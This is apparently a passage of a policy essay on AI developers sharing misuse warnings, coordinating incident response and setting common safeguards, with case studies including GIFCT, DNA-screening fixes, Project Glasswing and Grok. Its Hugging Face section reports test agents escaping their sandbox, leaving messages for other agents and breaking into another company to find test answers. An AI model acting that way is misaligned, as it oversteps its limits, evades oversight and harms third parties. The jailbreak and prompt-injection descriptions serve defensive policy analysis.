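| Neither shares | $10 million | $10 million |
| Both share | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |
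| Only A shares | $10 million | $5 million |

If both companies share, each cuts its spending by a third. But B does even better by accepting A's information and giving nothing back, because A then has to spend more and B learns more from A. A is tempted to do the same, and if neither shares, each spends $10 million again. Because of this free riding, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that sharing needs some added incentive to last. In this example, sharing lowers the cost and leaves protection unchanged, but in their general model protection can rise or fall.

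Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about spending. They found that sharing information and spending on security are complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. The companies in their model sell competing products to customers who care about security, so both sharing and spending can attract business. The companies choose how much to spend and share, and then set their prices. Sharing is worth more when the products are close substitutes, partly because it raises demand for both products and eases the pressure to cut prices.

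So the disagreement depends largely on whether customers pay for security. They probably do when the attacks are on them. If a hidden instruction on a web page can make an AI agent hand over a company's files, that company has good reason to choose a safer agent. Customers have less reason to pay for safeguards against misuse. Someone who uses a chatbot to write advertisements gains little from its refusal to discuss nerve agents with other people, and may be annoyed when a filter blocks a harmless question. For misuse, the 2003 model therefore looks closer to the truth, and developers that receive good warnings may cut back on their own testing. Neither model gives much weight to harm suffered by people who aren't customers, which is most of the harm from misuse.

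Developers have other reasons to keep quiet about attacks. They like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, and telling five rivals about a successful jailbreak undermines that claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. The Forum expects companies to hold back if sharing a problem could trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. Uncertainty about antitrust law may also deter legitimate cooperation, and *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to prevent this.

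Privacy also limits what developers can share. The most useful evidence of misuse is often the conversation itself, which may reveal the user's health problems or an employer's secrets. A developer can remove these details, but that takes time, and a rival may need some of them to recognise the same person on its own service.

A collection of working jailbreaks is as useful to attackers as to defenders. As an illustration, if each company had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with six companies and 33% with 20. A forum might therefore hesitate to admit new members even if they were all honest.

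### Private warnings and public reports

Developers can also publish what they find. Meserole cites a November 2025 Google report on malware that, while running, had an AI model write new malicious functions on demand. He also cites an August 2025 Anthropic report on unsophisticated criminals who sold ransomware that AI had written for them. OpenAI has published such reports since 2024, and an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's indicator lists one on a covert Iranian influence operation.

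A public report reaches people no industry forum would admit, including victims, the police and the smallest start-ups. But attackers can read it too, so the developer has to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the attack, and other developers often need those details to build a defence. The developer also chooses which cases to publish, and has little reason to include the ones it handled badly.

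Publishing information about attacks and sharing it privately work better together. Before the agreement, the Forum arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports. A company can publish the outline of a case and give the working details privately to those who can fix the problem.

Most of the world's developers don't receive what Forum members share privately. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so companies like SpaceXAI would presumably be included before any small start-up. A small developer can read the public reports but may have nobody who can use them to build a filter.

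It would be hard to admit some Chinese developers to the group, because members now use the channel to detect them by sharing information about their accounts. Yet the public would benefit if DeepSeek fixed a jailbreak that helps people make weapons, regardless of what its developer had copied.

Companies that release open-weight models can join the Forum, and Meta, which has released several, is a member. Such a developer can use a warning to improve its next model, but not to fix the copies people have already downloaded. Many of those copies run on rented computers, and the companies that rent out the computers can ban accounts. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computers on a large scale, are Forum members, but many smaller hosting companies aren't.

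A neutral intermediary can reach some developers that a group of rival developers can't. The CERT Coordination Center, for example, reached DeepSeek in 2025. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that submits reports of AI flaws directly to the Center. Outside researchers can also warn several developers about the same flaw. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement and explicitly lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other developers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes involving the government more directly through monthly meetings between model providers, the National Security Agency and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

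All of these depend on someone reading the message. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed what is now SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

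## Responding together to an incident

Some incidents require several companies to act at once. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing goes on all the time, in several directions, and mostly before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body of an incident, usually because a law or order requires it. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it, often in a hurry and with incomplete knowledge.

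A company can be good at reporting incidents and bad at responding to them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a legal duty to report incidents doesn't give anyone the ability to deal with them. It also warns against deadlines so short that the company has to report before it has found the cause. It says the affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff mostly lead the response, with help from outside lawyers, forensic specialists and sometimes government agencies. That arrangement suits an incident at one company but works less well when several are vulnerable to the same attack.

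### Which steps need more than one company

A response usually has six steps, and only some of them require companies to act together.

| Step | What happens | Must companies act together? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices the attack | No, though each company may see only part of it |
| Notify | Whoever noticed it tells the others at risk | Yes |
| Contain | Companies ban accounts, cancel passwords or switch off a feature | Only if one controls something that another needs |
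| Fix | Each company removes the weakness | No, unless they share a supplier |
| Disclose | The companies tell the public | They need to agree on a date |
| Review | Each works out what went wrong | No, though others can learn from the result |

Suppose a gang has a jailbreak that gets three developers' models to write ransomware. The first developer to notice can protect its own model on its own. If it keeps quiet, the gang can keep using the other two. If it publishes the details right away, other gangs can use the jailbreak on them too. So it has to tell the other developers and give them time to protect their models before it publishes.

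The three developers don't have to choose the same fix. One might retrain its model, another might add a filter, and the third might switch off the feature that the gang was using. The CERT Coordination Center handled the jailbreak of spring 2025 in roughly this way, with one publication date for all eight companies and no common remedy.

### GIFCT's protocol for filmed attacks

Online platforms have practised this kind of response for longer than AI developers have. On 15 March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the video spread across all the large social networks. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) then wrote a procedure for future attacks of this kind, the Content Incident Protocol, and rehearsed it with police and governments at Europol's headquarters that September. They first used it a month later, after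 a livestreamed attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* sets out four conditions, all of which had to hold:

- a terrorist or other mass attack has taken place in the real world
- the attacker or an accomplice has filmed it or broadcast it live
- the video shows murder or attempted murder
- the video is spreading on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it soon will be

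GIFCT's board, which is made up of member companies, makes the formal decision. GIFCT then alerts every member, the government of the country concerned and its own advisory committee. Members can add hashes of the attacker's material to the shared database, but each still decides for itself what to remove. The protocol ends when attempts to upload the material have clearly fallen, and a debriefing follows.

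There used to be two lower levels. A "Content Incident" covered other material from the attacker, such as photographs or audio, and also opened the database. An "Incident" covered attacks that had drawn international attention or where the nature of the material was still unclear. It led only to an exchange of information.

The attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022 shows how fast the protocol works. The shooting began at 2:30 pm, according to the ADL, an American organisation campaigning against antisemitism and extremism. GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 pm, although its members were already exchanging information by then, and ended it almost 26 hours later. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) reports that in this time members added hashes for about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos. Near-identical copies count as one item, so these were different versions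 of the material, many presumably edited to avoid detection.

The count is weak evidence of how well the response worked, and GIFCT itself notes that it doesn't show how many people saw the video. Five days after the attack, the ADL's researchers could still find the footage easily, even though Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube all belonged to GIFCT. One reason may be that members could not yet share hashes of links or of the attacker's manifesto as a PDF. Someone could therefore link from a member's platform to a copy of the video on a site outside GIFCT.

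The work continues long after a protocol ends. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), by the end of 2025 the database held 46,280 hashes connected with Buffalo, nearly 120,000 from a killing in Udaipur, India, and three from a shooting in Louisville, Kentucky. When GIFCT responded to an attack in Montreal in June 2026, members added about six distinct items in 34 hours, according to its *Incident Response* (2026).

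In September 2025 GIFCT replaced the three levels with three types of equal rank. A "Perpetrator Content Incident" covers material the attacker made, and is the only type for which GIFCT opens the hash database. A "Digital Footprint Incident" covers attackers who were very active online but published nothing as part of the attack. An "Incident Advisory" covers confused or drawn-out events. GIFCT's members exchanged information about 113 attacks in 2025. GIFCT activated its framework for 14 of them and opened the database for only two.

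GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 21 more activations between January and early October 2026, seven of which opened the database. Some of the increase may come from the new definition, which no longer requires a video of a killing. GIFCT can only coordinate its own members, and X, one of its four founders, left in 2025.

AI developers could copy the structure more easily than the content. Outsiders can observe GIFCT's trigger, its board is in place before the attack, and it asks members only to look at the material and apply their own rules. Two shared severity scales for jailbreaks now exist in draft, so a similar protocol could start when someone shows that a jailbreak of the highest severity works on two companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends preparing response plans in advance, but it doesn't describe a trigger for a joint response.

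### How DNA suppliers repaired their screening

The best-documented joint fix involving AI took place in biotechnology. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which use software to screen each order for genes for dangerous substances, such as the poison ricin. In October 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software often missed them.

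Horvitz asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whether their systems could detect thousands of redesigned versions of ricin. He recalls in a Microsoft Research podcast that the versions went undetected at both companies. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that up to 100% escaped detection.

Microsoft then told a few trusted people, including biosecurity staff at the White House, and formed a team modelled on the emergency response teams that deal with software flaws. The team included specialists in biological threats and people who knew the screening tools. They soon found changes that let the software catch redesigned ricin, but a fix for one poison might not have worked for others. So they built a much larger test from 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*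 puts the number of redesigned versions at about 76,000.

The team ran this set through several screening tools before and after their makers updated them. Before the updates, the tools caught nearly all the original proteins, but their results on the redesigned ones were uneven. One tool missed more than 75% of the redesigned proteins, according to a *Science* news story reposted by Event Frontier. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the updated tools caught 97% on average.

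Detection clearly improved a lot, but it would be wrong to say that it rose from 25% to 97%. The 25% is for the worst tool, while the 97% is an average across tools and covers only the versions that computer predictions rated as more likely to still work. Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous.

The order in which people learned of the problem matters as much as the result. In about July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade body with more than 40 members in ten countries, about the flaw and the fix together. A first version of the paper came out in December 2024, and the final one appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Suppliers therefore had about five months to update their software before the public learned of the flaw, and about 15 months before the fuller account appeared.

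The team also had to decide how much to publish. Some of the experts it consulted wanted full openness so that others could build defences, and some wanted nothing published. The journal's reviewers asked for details that the team had held back. The team eventually sorted the sensitive material into three tiers by how much it would help someone do harm. A committee now reviews each request for access, under a scheme the team developed with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit.

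Several circumstances made this easier than most incidents will be. Nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw, so the team could work in secret for ten months, as Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience says that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. The suppliers compete fiercely, but they already had a trade body for this purpose. A design on a computer is also harmless until someone makes it, so suppliers have a chance to stop it. A developer whose model is already helping an attacker may have a trade body, but it has none of the other advantages.

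The suppliers worked towards the same goal with the same test cases, but their tools differed and received separate updates. Wittmann and his colleagues think there is more to do. Alexanian expects AI tools to produce designs less like anything in nature, which will require further updates, and Wittmann argues for several lines of defence so that not everything depends on screening.

### Project Glasswing

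Anthropic faced a similar choice about timing in 2026, when its model Claude Mythos proved able to find huge numbers of software flaws. Madhavi Singh wrote in the online magazine ProMarket that it found thousands in a single day, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, gave early access to more than 40 companies that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. Access was conditional on using the model only to find and repair flaws.

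Singh thinks this may break US antitrust law. The members privately share technical information and working methods, which could lead them to behave alike in the market, and they could be seen as jointly shutting out everyone else. In her example, Google can use the model to repair its own browser while a small rival has to wait. If the model later goes on general sale, attackers can use it to exploit the flaws that remain in the rival's browser. CrowdStrike likewise gained an advantage over smaller security companies. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also left out, and Singh finds it unclear how Anthropic decided whose software was critical.

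A defender of the project could answer that a general release would have given attackers the same tool on the same day. The head start exists only because some people don't have access. Many of the benefits also reach outsiders, because a repaired operating system protects everyone who uses it, including its maker's competitors. Google sells a rival to Claude, so Anthropic helped a competitor by including it, which a company seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to do.

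These points justify keeping the group closed, but they don't show that Anthropic chose the right members. A small browser company outside the group benefits from a safer operating system, but it still has to ship its own code unrepaired. Anthropic could answer much of this objection by publishing its criteria for membership, or by letting independent experts run the model on the software of companies too small to join.

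Singh also cites critics who suspect that the alarm about Mythos was partly marketing, and recalls that OpenAI once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, after which little happened. That comparison became weaker in July 2026, when Anthropic's researchers used Mythos to find new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, which GPT-2 could not have helped them do.

Singh would keep the project, but she proposes that its members ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letter could limit how long the exclusive access lasts and restrict information sharing to security. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several of these letters to companies that wanted to cooperate on protective equipment.

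The question of who gets early access has become more urgent since she wrote. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies called for "collective action" in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They warned that organisations such as hospitals and waterworks had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. An organisation that gets a repair tool six months after the first group may get it too late.

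### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents, which ran on these models, escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might have the answers to their test. No person was misusing the models, but the incident is a useful case for examining how companies notify each other.

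The table draws on OpenAI's technical report, Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| July 2026 | Who contacted whom | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | OpenAI to JFrog, a software company | Agents had exploited a flaw in JFrog's program Artifactory |
| By 16 | Hugging Face to law enforcement | An unknown party's AI agent had broken in |
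| 16 | Hugging Face to the public | The same |
| 16 | OpenAI to Hugging Face | Did the attack affect OpenAI? |
| 20 | OpenAI to Hugging Face | Please cancel some stolen access keys |
| 20 | Hugging Face to OpenAI | We already have |
| 20 | OpenAI to Hugging Face | The attack probably came from our test |
| 21 | OpenAI to the public | Our models were responsible |

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the victim, on 16 July, it did not suspect that it had caused the attack. It noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel access keys it had found while investigating, and the reply made it realise that the two companies were looking at the same incident. *Reuters* reported that the agents had by then gone unnoticed for over a week, and that Hugging Face had contained the break-in and the FBI had been alerted before OpenAI knew (Paganini,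 2026).

OpenAI had earlier chances to find out. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission and leave messages for other agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents overloaded OpenAI's internal research copy of Artifactory. OpenAI repaired it, warned its maker, JFrog, and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. The agents found another way out on 8 July.

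The warning to JFrog was prompt, but it could not have protected Hugging Face because it concerned a different flaw from the one the agents used on 8 July. The leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI lacked information that another part of the company had. OpenAI's report says they didn't know about the agents' message board or realise how significant it was.

A better channel between companies would probably have helped little, because Hugging Face's public notice reached OpenAI the day it appeared. It would have helped more if OpenAI had had a rule to check its own tests first whenever anyone reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent. Other developers run similar tests and could adopt the same rule without agreeing on anything else.

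Hugging Face contained the attack alone. Fortune (2026) reports that it had to work out what the intruder was doing from about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which had failed. If OpenAI had identified its agents a week earlier, Hugging Face would have known whom to call and might not have involved the police. But Hugging Face didn't need OpenAI to end the attack, because it had already cancelled the stolen keys by the time OpenAI asked.

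OpenAI hired outside specialists for the review, including CrowdStrike, to check its findings. It also asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour and publish their own report. It plans a more centralised process for responding to incidents. The technical report gives other developers a detailed account of how a test can escape, which few companies would want to publish about themselves.

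### Two disclosures about cryptography

AI companies have also had to decide what to do when their own models discover a danger. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on two algorithms. One was HAWK, a digital signature scheme that proves who sent data and is designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher that keeps data private. Anthropic could publish both findings because neither affected any system in use.

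On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping the methods secret. According to the statement, the public faces no immediate threat, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

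The two companies found the weaknesses independently, then coordinated on disclosure. The independent discoveries strengthen the evidence that the weaknesses are real. They also suggest that the weaknesses won't stay secret, because a third developer with a strong enough model could find them too. If either company had published alone, it would have exposed everyone who relies on the affected algorithms, including the other company.

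Neither of them can carry out the repair, because banks, governments and software makers all have to replace the old algorithms in their own systems. That work is slow, but they can start without knowing which algorithms are weak, since the advice is to adopt the newer standards in any case. Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the change.

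But secrecy means that people outside the small group that knows the details must either trust the companies' reassurance or guess. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) repeated a newspaper report that one widely used standard was safe. Governments are in a better position only if someone briefs them. The United States briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was genuine, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

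### What the US government offers

The companies could take the cryptography findings straight to the government because they were large and well connected. A smaller developer may not know whom to call. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, addressed this in January 2025 with its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook explains how companies that build or use AI can tell the agency about flaws and incidents, provides reporting checklists, and describes what the agency does with the information. It covers notification well, but reporting is voluntary.

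The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a more permanent body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and other sectors already have such centres, where companies pool warnings about attacks. The AI centre was still only a plan when Singh wrote about it in 2026. She hopes it would spare AI companies the need for private alliances like Project Glasswing. It could replace Glasswing's information sharing, and smaller companies might find it easier to join. But Glasswing's members mainly wanted access to Mythos, which the centre would not provide.

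## The argument for uniform safeguards

FAR.AI's tests of July 2026 found large gaps between the safeguards of leading developers. Such gaps are the main reason for wanting all developers to protect their models equally well. The argument has five steps:

1. Several developers' models can do the harmful task.
2. Misusers can switch from one model to another at low cost.
3. So the least protected model determines how much danger the public faces.
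4. Strict safeguards cost a developer customers, so each developer protects too little when it acts alone.
5. So a common minimum would make everyone safer.

Strictly speaking, this is an argument for a common minimum and not for identical safeguards.

### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, and sometimes only the largest. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer security and illustrated it with a city's defences:

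- total effort: the strength of the wall depends on the sum of all the builders' work
- weakest link: the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as its lowest point
- best shot: the city has several walls, and only the highest matters

The success of developers' safety work can depend on their total effort, the best single effort or the weakest one. Total effort matters for threat reports, because each one published adds to what the police and other companies know. Defending against a new jailbreak depends on the best single effort, because a defence that one developer finds and shares can protect the others. But a determined misuser will use whichever model refuses least, so stopping that person depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards.

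Suppose 100 people want help with a crime, and five developers' safeguards would stop 99, 95, 90, 80 and 40 of them. Assume that anyone who can get past a strict safeguard can also get past a laxer one. If all 100 can switch freely between models, they end up using the one with the laxest safeguards, and 60 succeed. If they never switch, and 20 of them happen to use each model, about 19 succeed.

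| Change | Successes if everyone switches | Successes if nobody switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 19 |
| A stops 100 instead of 99 | 60 | 19 |
| A, B, C and D all stop 100 | 60 | 12 |
| E stops 80 instead of 40 | 20 | 11 |

If all would-be criminals switch to E, the laxest of the five companies, perfect safeguards at the other four prevent no crimes. Raising E's safeguards to the level of D, the next laxest, prevents two thirds of the crimes. If nobody switches, safeguards at the stricter companies do prevent crimes, but improving E still prevents slightly more than perfecting the other four.

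If getting past a safeguard is partly luck, someone who tries every model gets several chances. Suppose five models have different safeguards, each of which independently stops 80% of people. About 67% of those who tried all five would get past at least one. If the safeguards were identical, only 20% would, because anyone stopped by one would be stopped by all of them. This is a reason to make safeguards the same rather than just equally strong, although a jailbreak that works on one would then work on all of them.

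### Why companies may protect too little

In Varian's model, each company chooses a level of effort, x, and the chance of avoiding a disaster is P(x). If a company values avoiding the disaster at v and each unit of effort costs c, its expected payoff is vP(x) − cx. It therefore increases its effort until vP′(x) = c, where the expected benefit of one more unit equals its cost.

Suppose, for example, that P(x) is 1 − e^(−x), so that each unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk, and that effort costs 1 per unit. A disaster would cost Company A 20 and Company B 4. A would like a 95% chance of avoiding it, but B is content with 75%. Since misusers go to the laxer company, A gains nothing by doing more than B, and both settle at 75%. Their combined costs, including expected losses from a disaster, would be lowest if both chose 92%.

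B would lose by agreeing to 92%, because the extra effort costs it about 1.1 and saves it only about 0.7. A gains more than B loses, so A could pay B to agree, or a law could require 92%. Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of care and a company that falls short pays the other company's losses if something goes wrong.

If the disaster would also cause the public a loss of 76, the best level rises to 98%. Two companies that considered only their own interests would never agree to that level, however well they cooperated. This matters for AI because most of the harm from misuse falls on outsiders.

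Companies protect too little because they differ from one another and because outsiders bear much of the harm, not because of the weakest-link structure. Hirshleifer found that this structure reduces the shortfall in public goods, and in Varian's model companies with identical costs and benefits have no shortfall. Nobody can rely on someone else's effort when the smallest contribution decides the result. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. People in their experiments took advantage of others' contributions least under the weakest-link rule. Varian also shows that when companies' costs differ, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may be laxer than all the others.

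The model is also plainly wrong about AI in implying that strict developers should relax their safeguards to the level of their laxest rival, because any extra protection would be wasted. Anthropic and OpenAI had not done this when FAR.AI tested their models. They presumably benefit from their own safeguards whatever their rivals do, through a better reputation or fewer lawsuits, for example, and many of their staff care about preventing harm. So the claim that developers protect too little on their own is much truer of some than of others.

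### The race to release

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give another reason why developers may take too few precautions. Testing a model takes time, and the first company to release a new kind of product often gets the largest reward. A company that cuts its testing is more likely to come first, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs too, a pattern economists call a race to the bottom. If they all cut equally, they release their products in the same order as before, but the products are more dangerous.

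Drug companies also want to release products quickly, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures were weaker in AI when they wrote, partly because customers couldn't judge how safe a system was.

The argument depends on the first company to enter a market gaining an advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast.

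A race also affects some safeguards more than others. Testing before release delays a product, but a company can add a filter or ban an account afterwards. Developers who hesitate to filter are more often worried about annoying customers than about falling behind. Anthropic refuses to write exploits even though it loses some customers as a result, so this worry doesn't always prevent a safeguard.

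### Do misusers switch?

For many kinds of hacking, people who misuse AI have plenty of models to choose from. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by the security company XBOW in which several cheaper models, including Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the open-weight GLM-5.2, did very well at many hacking tasks. Six months earlier, models of this class had struggled with moderately complex tasks. The newer models are also cheap enough to run repeatedly on the same problem, which can make up for lower ability.

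There are fewer models to choose from for the hardest tasks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December 2026 that two models had just solved the most difficult hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. If only two models can do something, only their developers' safeguards matter, and those two developers could agree on safeguards between themselves.

It is harder to find out whether people move from one model to another. Threat reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are limited evidence, since a company can see what someone did before it banned them but not where they went next. OpenAI's October 2025 report did describe groups that used ChatGPT alongside other companies' models.

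In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers take hacking programs originally written for security testers and connect them either to cheap open-weight models or to models accessed through illegal resellers. A reseller buys access from a developer and passes it on, so the developer may never learn who the real user is.

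*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups using AI agents. Loui says that the safeguards on models like DeepSeek's are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who meets a refusal can start a new session. In one case, an attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an agent for a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes, without being told how to look for one.

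This shows that attackers have good alternatives to the strictest models, but not how many of them tried a strict model first. The existence of resellers suggests that switching has limits, because few people would pay a criminal for access to a closed model if open-weight models served every purpose equally well. Resale also creates a weakness that a rule about refusals wouldn't fix, because access to even a well-protected model can be resold if the checks on customers are weak.

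The damage an attacker does depends on the target's defenses as well as on the least protected model. The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, and that none of them exploited a new kind of weakness. A hospital that has patched its software is safer whichever model the attacker uses.

### What Grok showed

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December Elon Musk, whose company xAI owned X and made Grok, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

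*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two estimates of how many of Grok's images were sexual. The *New York Times* used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexual images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 that just over three million were sexual images of men, women or children.

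The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in total. With sampling error alone, the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The Center counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and neither method could establish who had consented. Even so, both estimates far exceed anything known from earlier websites. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

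Other developers' refusals did not protect the people in these pictures, as the weakest-link model predicts. But the case fits the claim about switching less well. Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, and most of Grok's users had apparently not looked for them. They used a free tool built into a site they already visited. When X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, the number of images fell considerably. Some users may have moved to Grok's own app and website, where outsiders couldn't count the images, but this small obstacle seems to have deterred many people.

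The case supports the claim that lax safeguards can be good for business, at least for a while. X's head of product announced record engagement during the surge, although he didn't mention the images. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She believes the missing safeguards were deliberately left out for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

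The consequences for the company came slowly. In mid-January X stopped Grok's public account from putting real people in bikinis, but Grok still put them in leotards, and its app and website still made sexual images in private. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still hosted in June. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the British MP Jess Asato asked a court in July to order permanent safeguards. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December.

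The European Union has turned the fifth step of the argument into law. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems there unless the systems have adequate safeguards against making child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

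A minimum standard only works if the laxest provider follows it. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. That is too early to call the ban a failure, but *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had already warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper means of enforcing it. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule. An older law already required X to assess the risks of its service, and none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok.

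### Open-weight models and the value of delay

If the example also includes a sixth model, an open-weight one that stops only 10 of the 100 misusers, and everyone can switch to it, then 90 succeed. No agreement among the developers of the other five models changes that.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An agreement among the leading developers of closed models can therefore keep a new hacking ability from people determined to misuse it for about half a year, or longer if developers of open-weight models join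 or fall further behind.

Half a year can make a large difference if defenders act quickly enough. If a new model can find flaws in a hospital's software, the agreement may prevent an attack if the hospital needs four months to repair them, but if it needs two years, it will still be exposed for most of that time. The NCSC's findings are discouraging because the attackers it observed were using weaknesses that organisations should have repaired long before. With weapons, more time helps only if someone uses it to strengthen other defences, such as the screening of DNA orders.

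A misuser who switches to another available model may still have to pay, prove his identity, learn to run the model himself or accept worse results. Each obstacle stops some people and gives investigators more time to notice the others. So a strict developer does some good even when another is lax, and most threats probably fall between the two columns of the table.

### When the minimum becomes the maximum

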